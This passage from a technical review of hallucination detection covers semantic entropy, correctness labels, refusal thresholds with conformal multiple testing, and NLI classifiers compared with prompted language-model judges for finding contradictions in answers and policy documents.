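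**How each cluster's probability was calculated** may explain some of the low scores in OpenHalDet, which used likelihoods where they were available. Farquhar and colleagues found little difference between likelihoods and counts, but Li, Magesh and Veeravalli found a large one. For Llama 3.1 8B, their likelihood version scored 0.622 on HaluEval and 0.653 on CoQA, 17 and 20 points below the counting version. They don't explain the gap, but one possible cause is that they sampled from the model's whole vocabulary, whereas Farquhar and colleagues excluded unlikely tokens. Using likelihoods can't account for the low scores in the other two benchmarks, because both used counts.

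**Longer answers** probably hurt too, though the evidence is less direct. When Li, Magesh and Veeravalli ran Qwen3-4B on CoQA, it gave long answers, and the counting version fell to 0.336, far below chance. Two scores that use degrees of similarity did much better, with 0.819 for the "soft" number of meanings and 0.809 for lexical similarity, which measures shared words. Long answers tend to differ in some detail, so clustering them is a poor test of whether they agree on the main point. But the experiment changed the model as well as the length. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with written-out solutions, the counting version scored 0.61 to 0.64 and lexical similarity 0.76 to 0.84.

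**Changing the entailment model** can also change the result, as Hoche and colleagues showed by replacing only that model. The next section covers more experiments of this kind. Tests by Ciosek and colleagues suggest that using five samples instead of ten would make a smaller difference.

OpenHalDet also leaves out responses in which the model declined to answer. If models decline mostly when they are unsure, this removes many of the questions where disagreement would have been easiest to see. Li and colleagues did not report testing this.

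### How correctness labels distort a score

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Few researchers can check thousands of answers by hand, so most use a program to compare each answer with a reference answer.

A common choice is the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. Three examples show what can go wrong with the usual formula:

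| Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1.00 | right |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | wrong |
| The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Madrid | 0.83 | right |

Farquhar and colleagues rejected word overlap as a way to grade their sentence-length answers because a correct sentence shares too few words with a short reference answer (second row). They used GPT-4 instead, after comparing several automatic methods with human judgements.

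Labels made by word overlap favour detectors that also measure word overlap. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli labelled the same answers a second time with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a judge. It rated how well each answer agreed with the reference, and a rating above 80 out of 100 counted as correct. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA were:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
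| Lexical similarity | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Semantic entropy, counts | 0.852 | 0.858 |
| Semantic entropy, likelihoods | 0.653 | 0.641 |
| "Soft" number of meanings | 0.898 | 0.932 |

Comparing words seems to work better than comparing meanings with the first set of labels, but it is 12 points worse with the second. Semantic entropy's score hardly changed, which suggests that the choice between these two kinds of label isn't the main reason it scores low elsewhere.

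A language-model judge makes its own mistakes. ROUGE-L marked 63% of the questions here as unreliable and the judge marked 84%, so the two methods disagreed on at least a fifth of them. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli report no human labels that could show which is more accurate. A judge can also share a bias with the detector. If the reference answer is "1998" and a strict judge marks "1 October 1998" as wrong because of the extra detail, a detector that treats years and full dates as different answers gets credit for finding an error, although the answer was right.

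Bera and colleagues labelled an answer correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and a reference answer's embedding was above 0.85. Test pairs by Hoche and colleagues suggest that this rule is risky. On average, full sentences paired with equivalent bare names scored far below 0.85, while texts paired with copies containing a false key fact scored above it. The two studies may have used different encoders, but such a rule could easily mark many correct sentences as wrong.

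If labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and *b* the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=0.5+(1-a-b)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels of each kind are wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Random errors alone would lower 0.790 to 0.595 only if about a third of the labels of each kind were wrong. That is a high error rate even for a crude method, so other differences probably contributed to the gap.

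The choice of labels can also raise a detector's score. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli labelled questions instead of single answers, and normally counted a question as reliable only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers matched the reference. Answers that match the same reference usually agree with each other, so the label partly measures the same agreement that the detectors measure. When they lowered the requirement on HaluEval from 18 answers to 14, the AUROC of counting-based semantic entropy for Mistral 7B fell from 0.823 to 0.756. This labelling rule may be one reason why their scores are much higher than those in the other 2026 benchmarks.

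### Setting a threshold and refusing to answer

AUROC describes a ranking, but a system that warns users or declines to answer needs a threshold. Developers usually set one by collecting labelled questions like those the system will face, sorting them by score and choosing the threshold that meets a target, such as 90% accuracy among the remaining answers. They need a second set of labelled questions to check the threshold, because it tends to look best on the data used to choose it.

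Farquhar and colleagues measure the benefit as rejection accuracy, the share of correct answers among those that remain after the system refuses the most uncertain questions. Ranked by suspicion score from most to least suspicious, the six answers from the first section were wrong, right, wrong, right, right and wrong. Answering everything gives 50% accuracy. Refusing the most suspicious answer raises this to 60%, and refusing the top three raises it to 67%. Stricter refusal doesn't always help, because refusing the top five leaves only answer F, the repeated misconception, and accuracy drops to zero.

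Averaging this accuracy over all refusal rates gives the area under the rejection accuracy curve, or AURAC. Unlike AUROC, it depends heavily on how often the model answers correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time has an AURAC of about 0.9 even if it refuses questions at random, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing detectors on the same answers.

For Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, about 365 of every 1,000 questions were reliable according to ROUGE-L labels. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli set each threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of the reliable questions. At that setting, counting-based semantic entropy flagged 58% of the unreliable ones. A system that refused every flagged question would still answer about 329 reliable and 265 unreliable questions, raising the reliable share from 37% to 55%. It would also refuse about 36 reliable questions.

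A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. On TriviaQA with Mistral 7B, lexical similarity had an AUROC of 0.856, but at the 10% limit it caught none of the unreliable questions. This can happen if just over a tenth of the reliable questions score at least as high as every unreliable one.

Thresholds also transfer badly between kinds of question. Cherif chose thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, using the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA, where nearly every answer was wrong, averaged an F1 of 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, where nearly every answer was right. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.05. On Natural Questions, the same thresholds had an F1 of 0.82, but flagging every answer would have scored 0.85.

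### Limiting false alarms when combining several scores

Since no score is best everywhere, a system might compute several and flag a question if any of them is high. But each extra score can add false alarms. If three independent scores each flag 10% of reliable questions, together they flag about 27% (1 − 0.9³).

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli address this with multiple testing, a branch of statistics that limits such errors. They first collect a calibration set *C*, normally of 1,000 questions that the model answers reliably. For a new question, they count how many calibration questions have a score at least as high and convert this into a conformal p-value:

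$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1+|C|}$$

If 29 of 1,000 calibration questions score at least as high, *p* is 30/1001, or about 0.03. A small *p* means that a reliable question would rarely score so high. Converting scores to *p* also puts different kinds of scores on the same scale.

The program then sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and flags the question if, for any position *j*,

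$$p_{(j)}\le\frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K}1/i}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and ε makes the test stricter to allow for the limited size of the calibration set. With three scores, α = 0.1 and ε close to 0, the limits are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.055. The program flags a question with p-values of 0.030, 0.034 and 0.20 because the second is below its limit. It doesn't flag a question with p-values of 0.030, 0.20 and 0.40, because all three are above their limits. One very unusual score is enough for a flag, but a moderately unusual score leads to one only if other scores are also unusual.

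With a large enough calibration set, this method keeps the false-alarm rate, the share of reliable questions that the system flags, below α with high probability. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of flags that are mistaken, which also depends on how common errors are, or the share of errors that the system finds.

On CoQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the combined test caught 74% of the unreliable questions at the 10% limit, compared with 58% for counting-based semantic entropy and 72% for the best single score. Averaged over all models, datasets and both kinds of label, its AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score, the "soft" number of meanings. However, weak scores can make the combined test less accurate. On Qwen3-4B's long answers, its AUROC was 0.761, lower than that of both lexical similarity and the "soft" number of meanings.

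The guarantee also assumes that new reliable questions resemble those in the calibration set. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli calibrated on a mixture of questions from CoQA and TriviaQA and found that the AUROC on each changed by less than 0.003. Both datasets were part of the mixture, so this doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise on other kinds of questions. The threshold failures in HalluScan are a reason to check the false alarm rate on such questions before relying on the guaranteed limit.

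## Controlled comparisons: prompted language models and fine-tuned classifiers as judges

Experiments that use the same texts and change only the judge measure more directly how much the comparison step matters. In these experiments, prompted language models and NLI classifiers did about equally well on short factual answers. On policy documents, the best prompted models did far better than the classifiers, partly because they could read the text around each clause.

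### How the two judges differ

| | NLI classifier | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | two texts, sometimes with the question attached | two texts, instructions and any other context that fits |
| Output | a probability for each label | usually a word, sometimes with a reason |
| Cost | little computation per pair | a call to a much larger model per judgement |
| Repeatability | the same weights for as long as the user keeps them | can change with the prompt, the service and the model version |
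| New task | needs new training data | needs new instructions |

A classifier outputs probabilities, so the user can choose a threshold or use the probabilities directly in a graded score. A prompted judge replies in text, and the program that extracts the label can fail. The script in *Math Natural Language Inference* counted keywords in the first sentence of each reply and defaulted to neutral when it couldn't interpret the reply. In a semantic entropy detector, a formatting failure like this would put two equivalent answers in separate clusters.

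### The 2024 comparison of entailment judges

Farquhar and colleagues considered both kinds of judge for semantic entropy. The classifier was DeBERTa-large trained on MNLI, and the language models included Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompt contains the question and the two answers, followed by "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" They run it once for each direction of entailment.

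In the paper's supplement, the researchers compared the judges with human raters and tested how well the resulting detectors worked. They chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with the raters and led to good error detection. DeBERTa missed slightly more entailments. Hoche and colleagues cite the paper as finding that switching between ready-made judges brings only limited improvement.

That ranking is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun the original prompted judge. McCabe and colleagues had to use the same prompt with GPT-4o-mini instead. The DeBERTa classifier is still available to download.

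### Short answers: small differences and some surprises

McCabe and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and a DeBERTa classifier matched a human annotator's clusters about equally well on questions with several meanings. They also tested questions for which the annotator had put all the answers in one cluster, so any split was an error. On these, the classifier kept 89% of pairs of answers together and GPT-4o-mini kept 80%, even though the classifier didn't see the question. With one annotator and no margins of error, this is weak evidence that the classifier is better, but it counts against assuming that the larger model must be better.

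Very short answers may not need either judge. Chejarla first counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly after minor clean-up, and then repeated the experiment with a small NLI classifier. The classifier lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100. This may be because short answers contain few paraphrases for a classifier to recognise, while wrongly merging answers such as "kiwano" and "kiwi" hides real disagreement. Chejarla didn't test this explanation, and a larger classifier might have done better.

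Differences between classifiers can be larger than the difference between a good classifier and a prompted model. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* tested five classifiers and GPT-4o on 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical problems. The best classifier got 78.1% right and GPT-4o got 72.7%, a difference of three pairs. The other four classifiers scored between 47.2% and 67.3%. Because 29 of the 55 pairs were not entailments, always answering "no" would have scored 52.7%, and three of the classifiers did no better. With so few pairs, the top score has a margin of error of about 11 points, and it probably overstates that classifier's accuracy because it is the highest of six.

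### Policy documents: the CLASH experiment

Rules are harder to compare than short answers because their scope matters. *CLASH* (November 2026) defines two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. A leave rule for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff don't conflict, because no employee is subject to both. A judge given only the two sentences may be unable to determine whom they cover.

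The researchers used 100 personnel policies from a local government, 43 from the University of South Florida and 52 non-disclosure agreements. They wrote conflicting clauses and inserted them into the policies, 100 for the local government and 50 for the university. For the non-disclosure agreements, they used 409 contradictions that human annotators had already marked between contract clauses and standard legal statements.

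The local-government collection has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. A program adds a sentence of context to each clause and uses embeddings to find clauses on similar topics, which leaves about 31,000 pairs. GPT-5 mini screens these and keeps 490. A language model then judges each remaining pair after reading the five clauses before and after each clause.

The DeBERTa classifier reached an F1 of 0.611 on the local-government policies, 0.469 on the university policies and 0.330 on the contracts. Among the prompted models, GPT-5.1 scored highest on the local-government policies (0.840) and the university policies (0.869), and Llama-4-Maverick scored highest on the contracts (0.921). The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 0.340 for the classifier, which doesn't fit the paper's detailed results for the policies.

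On the two policy collections, DeBERTa replaced only the second stage, so both kinds of judge assessed the same candidates. On the contracts, DeBERTa compared every statement with every clause, while the prompted models received only the 1,084 pairs that had passed the first stage, so the gap there reflects the preselection as well as the judge.

Some models also judged the policy pairs without the surrounding text, which separates the effect of the judge from the effect of context:

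| Judge | Local government, F1 | University, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, clauses alone | 0.611 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.1, clauses alone | 0.771 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.1, with context | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Phi-4, clauses alone | 0.453 | 0.165 |
| Phi-4, with context | 0.747 | 0.674 |

GPT-5.1 was already well ahead of DeBERTa without context, although the researchers attribute the gain to context. Changing the judge accounts for 70% of the gap on the local-government policies and 59% on the university policies, and context accounts for the rest. Context mainly removed false alarms, which fell from 29 to 5 in the first collection and from 29 to 6 in the second. The neighbouring text often contained an exception that resolved an apparent conflict.

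Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, did worse than DeBERTa without context, so a prompted judge is not automatically better than a classifier. Phi-4's counts of correct and false detections equal those of the first stage in both collections, so it must have accepted every scored candidate. The prompt described the pairs as likely contradictions but also told the judge to reject false positives.

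DeBERTa performed worst on conflicts that depend on scope or roles. It found 39% of the cases in which a specific provision contradicted a general rule. It missed nearly all conflicts over deadlines or effective dates, and nearly all conflicts over authority, in which two clauses give different officials the final say on the same decision.

These scores may overstate how well the method works in ordinary use. The researchers had planted the policy contradictions, and they didn't count a detection as a false alarm if it paired a planted clause with an unrelated one. This removed 184 of the 490 local-government candidates from the scoring. The method also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in a US federal personnel manual. For example, one university regulation allows the dismissal of non-permanent employees "without the right to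 grieve", while another lets them file a grievance if the university misapplies a regulation.

A prompted model did much worse when it had to find the conflicts as well as judge them. The researchers gave Mistral Large and Llama-4-Maverick one whole policy document at a time and told them to list every contradiction in it. Precision stayed below 14%, and F1 ranged from 0.201 to 0.232. On the same contradictions, the two-stage method reached an F1 of 0.640 to 0.809. Giving the judge search tools didn't help. The best such design scored 0.690 and 0.731 on the two policy collections, perhaps because the extra text gave the model irrelevant reasons to dismiss a conflict.

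### Replacing only the comparison model

Hoche and colleagues tried a third kind of judge, an encoder trained to recognise answers that give the same fact. It embeds the question together with each answer, then compares two answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is the same whichever answer comes first.

To train it, they sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 Natural Questions items, and a larger language model marked each answer right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. For each question, they drew a correct answer *a*, another correct answer *p* and an incorrect answer *n*, and minimised

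$$\text{loss}=\max\bigl(0,\ s(a,n)-s(a,p)+0.2\bigr)$$

where *s* is the similarity. If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.8 and the incorrect one has a similarity of 0.7 to *a*, the loss is 0.1. Training reduces it to zero by widening the gap to at least 0.2.

All three answers address the same question, so they differ little in topic and style, and the encoder has to distinguish them by the key fact. When the researchers instead took the incorrect answers from other questions, the average AUROC of a detector based on embedding similarity fell from 0.759 to 0.705.

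They then put the encoder into existing detectors and tested it on three text models and three models that answer questions about images. Each model faced three datasets, none of them used in training, for a total of 18 combinations. The average AUROC rose for every detector that compares answers:

| Detector | Usual comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, likelihoods | 0.610 | 0.726 |
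| Semantic entropy, counts | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The 120 improvements in 126 settings also include results from a detector that works from a single answer and uses the encoder only to weight the answer's tokens. That detector got worse for all three text models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The detectors that compare answers therefore account for at most three of the six failures and improved in at least 105 of their 108 settings.

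Hoche and colleagues call the comparison step the main bottleneck, but their table suggests that aggregation matters too. Semantic entropy and Kernel Language Entropy originally used the same DeBERTa model. Kernel Language Entropy keeps the model's graded probabilities instead of forming clusters, which raised the AUROC from 0.610 to about 0.68. That is more than half the gain from changing the judge, although the researchers had chosen the kernel settings that worked best. Making both changes raised the AUROC to 0.756.

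Incorrect answers never appear as matching pairs in training, so the encoder could have learned to recognise correct answers, which could raise the AUROC without improving the comparisons. Hoche and colleagues respond with an example in which two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.98, but a single pair is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from an encoder that they trained and tested without the questions. It had little information about whether an answer was correct, yet it kept about four-fifths of the gain over the untrained encoder.

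The encoder still makes mistakes. On the diagnostic pairs, its average similarity was 0.80 between short and long correct answers, 0.57 between full sentences and bare names, and 0.45 between sentences that differed in a key fact. The last two averages are close to the clustering threshold of 0.5, one on each side. Moving the threshold changes the results considerably; the counting version of semantic entropy scored 0.656 with a threshold of 0.3 and 0.751 with 0.7. The training method also treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, which is wrong for a request such as "Name a continent".

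### Does the choice of judge matter?

The new encoder produced a gain, whereas the earlier experiment found that the choice of judge made little difference. The two experiments compared different judges on different kinds of answers, so these findings may not conflict.

Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters. Hoche and colleagues set no length limit, so a one-word answer could be paired with a long explanation. Their classifier handled such pairs badly in the diagnostic tests. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with DeBERTa scored an average of only 0.577, and its score for Phi-3.5-mini was 0.458, which is below chance. With the new encoder, the score for Phi-3.5-mini rose to 0.843.

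The two findings are therefore compatible. If nearly all answers have the same form, two reasonable judges will mostly produce the same clusters, and the detectors built on them will have similar AUROCs. If the form varies widely, a judge that mistakes extra words for a different meaning can greatly lower its detector's AUROC. This explanation would be easy to test by running all the judges on the same questions with and without the brief-sentence instruction.

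A controlled comparison of judges should include a prompted language model. Hoche and colleagues compared their encoder with an NLI classifier, a general sentence encoder and the models' hidden states, but not with a language model prompted to compare answers. Their result shows that a better judge can help a great deal, but it isn't evidence that their encoder is better than a strong prompted model.

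### Errors of prompted judges

**Order.** Whether two texts are equivalent doesn't depend on which comes first, but a language model reads them in sequence, so its verdict might. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the sentences in 1,725 pairs were equivalent, then swapped the sentences. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.72, and GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. The small change may partly be ordinary randomness. Individual verdicts may still have changed, because F1 can stay steady when errors on some pairs replace errors on others. Swapping had a larger effect when the models had to choose the better of two longer answers, where F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini. A detector that asks about entailment in both directions gets the same pair of verdicts in either order, apart from randomness. Asking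 once about equivalence is cheaper, but the verdict can then depend on the order.

Changes to a prompt's instructions can have large effects on a model's performance. *CLASH* added 20 to 25 lines of advice on what to accept and reject for each type of contradiction. On the local-government policies, this raised the recall of Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 6% to 68%. On the university policies, it raised Phi-4's recall from 64% to 84% but lowered its precision from 71% to 40%, and it lowered GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.869 to 0.796. Advice that helps a weak model can therefore make a strong one worse, so a prompt tested on one model needs to be tested again on another.

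**Wrong labels on easy or unrelated pairs.** *Math Natural Language Inference* tested ten language models from 2023 and 2024 on 279 pairs of mathematical statements. Most models got over 90% of the contradictions right, but accuracy on neutral pairs ranged from 48% to 85%. Llama 3 labelled 35% of neutral pairs as contradictions, so language models produce false contradictions as well as classifiers. In another test, where the two statements were identical, the models failed to recognise entailment in 3 of 2,312 cases. One model's output gave the reason that identical statements were neutral because there was no inference between them. A program can avoid these rare failures by checking for identical texts before it calls the judge.

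Setting the temperature to 0, as in *CLASH*, removes the deliberate randomness from a judge's replies, but a commercial service may still return a different verdict on a repeat run. If a judge changed 2% of its verdicts at random, at least one of the nine comparisons for ten equivalent answers would change in about 17% of repeat runs.

Switching to another judge can change far more. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), two language models judging whether replies had equivalent content agreed with a kappa of only 0.38. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 judges with two experts at scoring how far the replies in a list shared a meaning. On 100 lists of five replies, the models gave the same score as the experts for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. The experts had settled their disagreements by discussion, so some of the mismatches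 probably concern borderline lists.

Requiring several models to agree reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, five models agreed on 65 of 89 pairs written by GPT-4, and their shared label matched the human one in 57 of the 65.

**Judging one's own output.** The same researchers had GPT-4 write pairs with a given label and later asked it to label them. It labeled 41.4% of the intended neutral pairs as entailments. Some of these new labels may have been corrections, because mathematicians who checked the 89 pairs agreed with only 83% of the intended labels.

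A judge's bias towards its own answers matters less in clustering than in grading, because both answers come from the same model and the judge only has to decide whether they match. A factual error shared by the generator and the judge could do more harm. For example, a model that wrongly treats two drug names as the same substance might use both names in its samples and then, as judge, cluster them together, so the score would show no disagreement. A judge from another developer might separate them, unless it had learned the same mistake. The GPT-4 experiment doesn't test for this.

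### What the judges cost

Hoche and colleagues found that comparing 20 sampled answers per question took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds with DeBERTa and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with their encoder. The encoder is about 30 times faster because it processes each answer once, whereas DeBERTa processes the answers in pairs. These times don't include the time to generate the answers, which every method needs.

Prompted judges are slower than fine-tuned classifiers. GPT-5.1 checked the 490 local-government pairs in *CLASH* in 73 seconds, running ten requests at once. At that rate, checking the 190 pairs formed by 20 answers would take about 28 seconds, or twice that for entailment in both directions. The comparison is rough because the *CLASH* prompts included surrounding clauses and the hardware was different. Greedy clustering would need to check far fewer pairs when most answers agree.

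A smaller model can cut the cost with little loss in performance. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared the 4-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 at checking answers against references, and their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. The small model more often rejected correct answers with unusual wording, a mistake that would wrongly separate equivalent answers in a clustering. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports a similar result for computer code. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the cheaper Flash-Lite mostly changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, though another replacement lowered it by 0.023 in one setting and 0.034 in another.

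### Choosing a judge

For short factual answers of similar form, the evidence supports using a well-chosen NLI classifier, which does about as well as a prompted model, costs little to run and gives graded scores. Because its weights are fixed, researchers can also repeat an analysis years later or compare two detectors knowing that the judge hasn't changed. But the classifier may still give different verdicts when the same answer is reworded, and it will repeat the same mistake on every run.

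The case for a prompted judge is stronger when the verdict depends on context, as with policy clauses, or on whether two texts are about the same thing, as in RefNLI, where Gemini raised far fewer false alarms than the classifiers. A prompted judge also scored slightly higher than the NLI version in the SelfCheckGPT experiments, though these used models from 2022 and 2023. For longer answers, Kossen and colleagues switched from DeBERTa to GPT-3.5 as a design choice and didn't report a comparison of the two. A prompt can also specify what a classifier's training leaves open, such as whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" should count as the same answer.

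An encoder trained on model answers suits factual questions whose answers vary widely in length, if there are enough questions with known answers to train it and choose a threshold. For large document collections, the judges can run in sequence. In *CLASH*, embeddings removed about 98% of the possible pairs before a language model judged any, and only 490 of the original 1.5 million pairs went to the expensive model.

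## Document studies: contradictions within and across long texts

To find contradictions in a long text such as a report or a novel, a program must first decide which pieces to compare. It can split the document into sentences and judge them in pairs, or give a language model the whole document and ask for contradictions. Splitting loses context and produces a huge number of pairs. Language models given the whole document have often missed contradictions or reported many that weren't there.

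### What fits into a classifier

Classifiers in the BERT family usually accept at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 words of English, for the premise and hypothesis together. Software often cuts off the rest without warning. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) presents a benchmark of documents with up to 2,200 tokens. If the hypothesis takes 30 tokens and the special tokens that mark the input take three, 479 are left for the premise, or 22% of the longest document. If the conflicting sentence is in the other 78%, the classifier never receives it. "Neutral" may then be the right label for the text it did receive, so the output doesn't show that the conflicting sentence was cut.

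A program can instead divide the document into windows and compare each sentence with every window. A document of 100 sentences and 2,200 tokens fits in five windows, so it needs 500 comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair of sentences. But a 479-token window is a much longer premise than most in SNLI and MNLI, so a classifier's accuracy on single sentences may not hold for windows.

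### How quickly the pairs multiply

A text of *n* sentences has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The table also gives the false alarms from a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of pairs, and the number of groups of three:

| Sentences | Pairs | False alarms at 1% | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 2 | 1,140 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 199 | 1,313,400 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 19,990 | 1,331,334,000 |

If a report of 200 sentences contains two real contradictions and the classifier finds both, about 1% of its flags are correct. This is the same base-rate problem as with the constructed test pairs, and it gets worse as texts get longer. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counted consistency errors in stories written by language models and found that they rise roughly in proportion to length. The number of sentence pairs grows with the square of length, so doubling a text's length roughly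 halves the share of pairs that conflict.

GPT-5's stories in that experiment averaged 9,050 words and 0.09 detected errors, or about one error in every eleven stories. At 15 words per sentence, each story has about 600 sentences, which form 179,700 pairs. A classifier that checks every pair with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,800 false alarms per story.

Long documents therefore need a shortlist of pairs. *CLASH* chooses pairs of policy clauses by the similarity of their embeddings, which can miss a contradiction whose two sides use different words. To find more of these, it had a language model write an imaginary clause contradicting each real one, then ranked candidates by their similarity to both the real and the imaginary clause. On the local-government policies, this raised the share of planted contradictions with a correct clause among the top 20 candidates from 81% to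 88%. After the whole first stage, eight of the 100 planted contradictions were still missing, so the judge could not detect them.

### What a sentence loses outside its document

Suppose a novel says of one sister, "She had never been to Paris," and of another, "She loved her years in Paris." A classifier that receives only those two sentences will probably report a contradiction. A program can replace the pronouns with names first, but if it uses the same sister's name in both sentences, it creates a contradiction that the novel doesn't contain.

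Rules also lose their scope when read out of context. *CLASH* gives the example of "The supervisor shall approve all requests", which could concern leave, overtime or purchasing. On the university policies, adding a sentence of context to each clause raised the share of contradictions for which a correct clause appeared in the top 20 from 74% to 98%. On the local-government policies, the share rose only from 80% to 81%, so the benefit depends heavily on the collection.

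The best amount of context for the final judgement also varied between document sets. With Llama-4-Maverick as judge, increasing the context from one clause on each side to ten raised precision on the university policies from 38% to 72%, with almost no loss of recall. On the local-government policies, the same change lowered recall from 76% to 62% and barely affected precision.

### Conflicts among three statements

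Some conflicts don't appear in any pair. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, give this example:

- The Smith family always vacations in tropical places during winter.
- The Smiths enjoy skiing every winter.
- The Smiths take only one vacation a year, always in winter.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three conflict, at least if the Smiths have to travel to ski. Even a perfect pairwise classifier would miss the contradiction. Checking every group of three is practical only for short texts, so these cases are the best argument for using a judge that reads the whole document.

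### Splitting text into claims

Sentences are also an awkward unit because one sentence can make several claims. For example, a generated biography might say "Born in Leeds, she studied chemistry and won the Faraday Prize in 1987". If all five resampled biographies give Leeds as her birthplace, four mention chemistry and none mentions the prize, then no sample supports the whole sentence, and the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT gives it the maximum score of 1.

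A fact-level version first has a language model split the sentence into claims, then scores each claim against the same samples:

| Text scored | Samples that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0 of 5 | 1.0 |
| She was born in Leeds | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| She studied chemistry | 4 of 5 | 0.2 |
| She won the Faraday Prize in 1987 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 |

Splitting a sentence into claims lets an editor keep the birthplace and check the prize. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the program must replace "she" with a name. Splitting also means that a passage of eight sentences with three claims each needs 480 comparisons with 20 samples, instead of 160. It doesn't solve the problem of samples that omit a fact, because a biography that leaves out a real prize still counts against the claim about that prize.

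### The biography experiment

The long-text version of semantic entropy avoids samples that don't address the claim, because each one answers a question about it. To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues picked 21 people at random from WikiBio, all with a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online, and had GPT-4 write a short biography of each. GPT-4 then split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and the researchers labelled 45 of them false. They agreed with every split, so this step caused no visible errors here, though the biographies averaged only 442 characters.

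A language model wrote six questions per claim. Its prompt ruled out yes-or-no questions and questions containing the claim's specific facts, since a question that mentions Leeds would invite the answer "Leeds". Three short answers to each question made 2,700 new answers for the 150 claims, and DeBERTa grouped each set of three with the original claim.

The researchers consider question writing the main source of error. The questions can miss an obvious part of the claim, and averaging the entropy over them then hides the uncertainty. Suppose a biography has the right birthplace but an invented birth year, and GPT-4 gives a different year each time. A question about the year has an entropy of 1.39 nats, and one about the place has 0. If three of the six questions are about the year, the claim scores 0.69. If only one is, it scores 0.23.

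Some of GPT-4's responses were also refusals. When more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown", the program assigned the maximum entropy. This treats a refusal as evidence against the claim, which is reasonable if refusals occur mainly when GPT-4 lacks the fact, but it would penalise true claims if they occurred for other reasons, such as privacy.

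The method had a clearly higher AUROC than two alternatives. The first asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The second gave GPT-4 the regenerated answers, asked ten times whether the original claim was true and counted the "yes" replies. The second alternative was slightly more accurate once the system had rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims. If all 30 rejected claims were false, accuracy would rise from 70% to 87.5%, the highest any detector could achieve at that rejection rate.

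With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.08 even if the claims were independent. The claims come from only 21 biographies, so the real margin is probably wider. The experiment supports the approach for short biographies of obscure people written by a 2023 model. It doesn't establish how well the approach works on a long report, where splitting the text into claims would be harder.

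### Rewriting each sentence in the same context

Mündler and colleagues (2023) kept the subject fixed more directly. After a model had written a text, they gave it the text before each sentence and had it write another sentence about the same subject and relation. A prompted language model then judged whether the two sentences contradicted each other. For ChatGPT, 17.7% of sentences were self-contradictory by this test, and the detector reached an F1 of about 80%.

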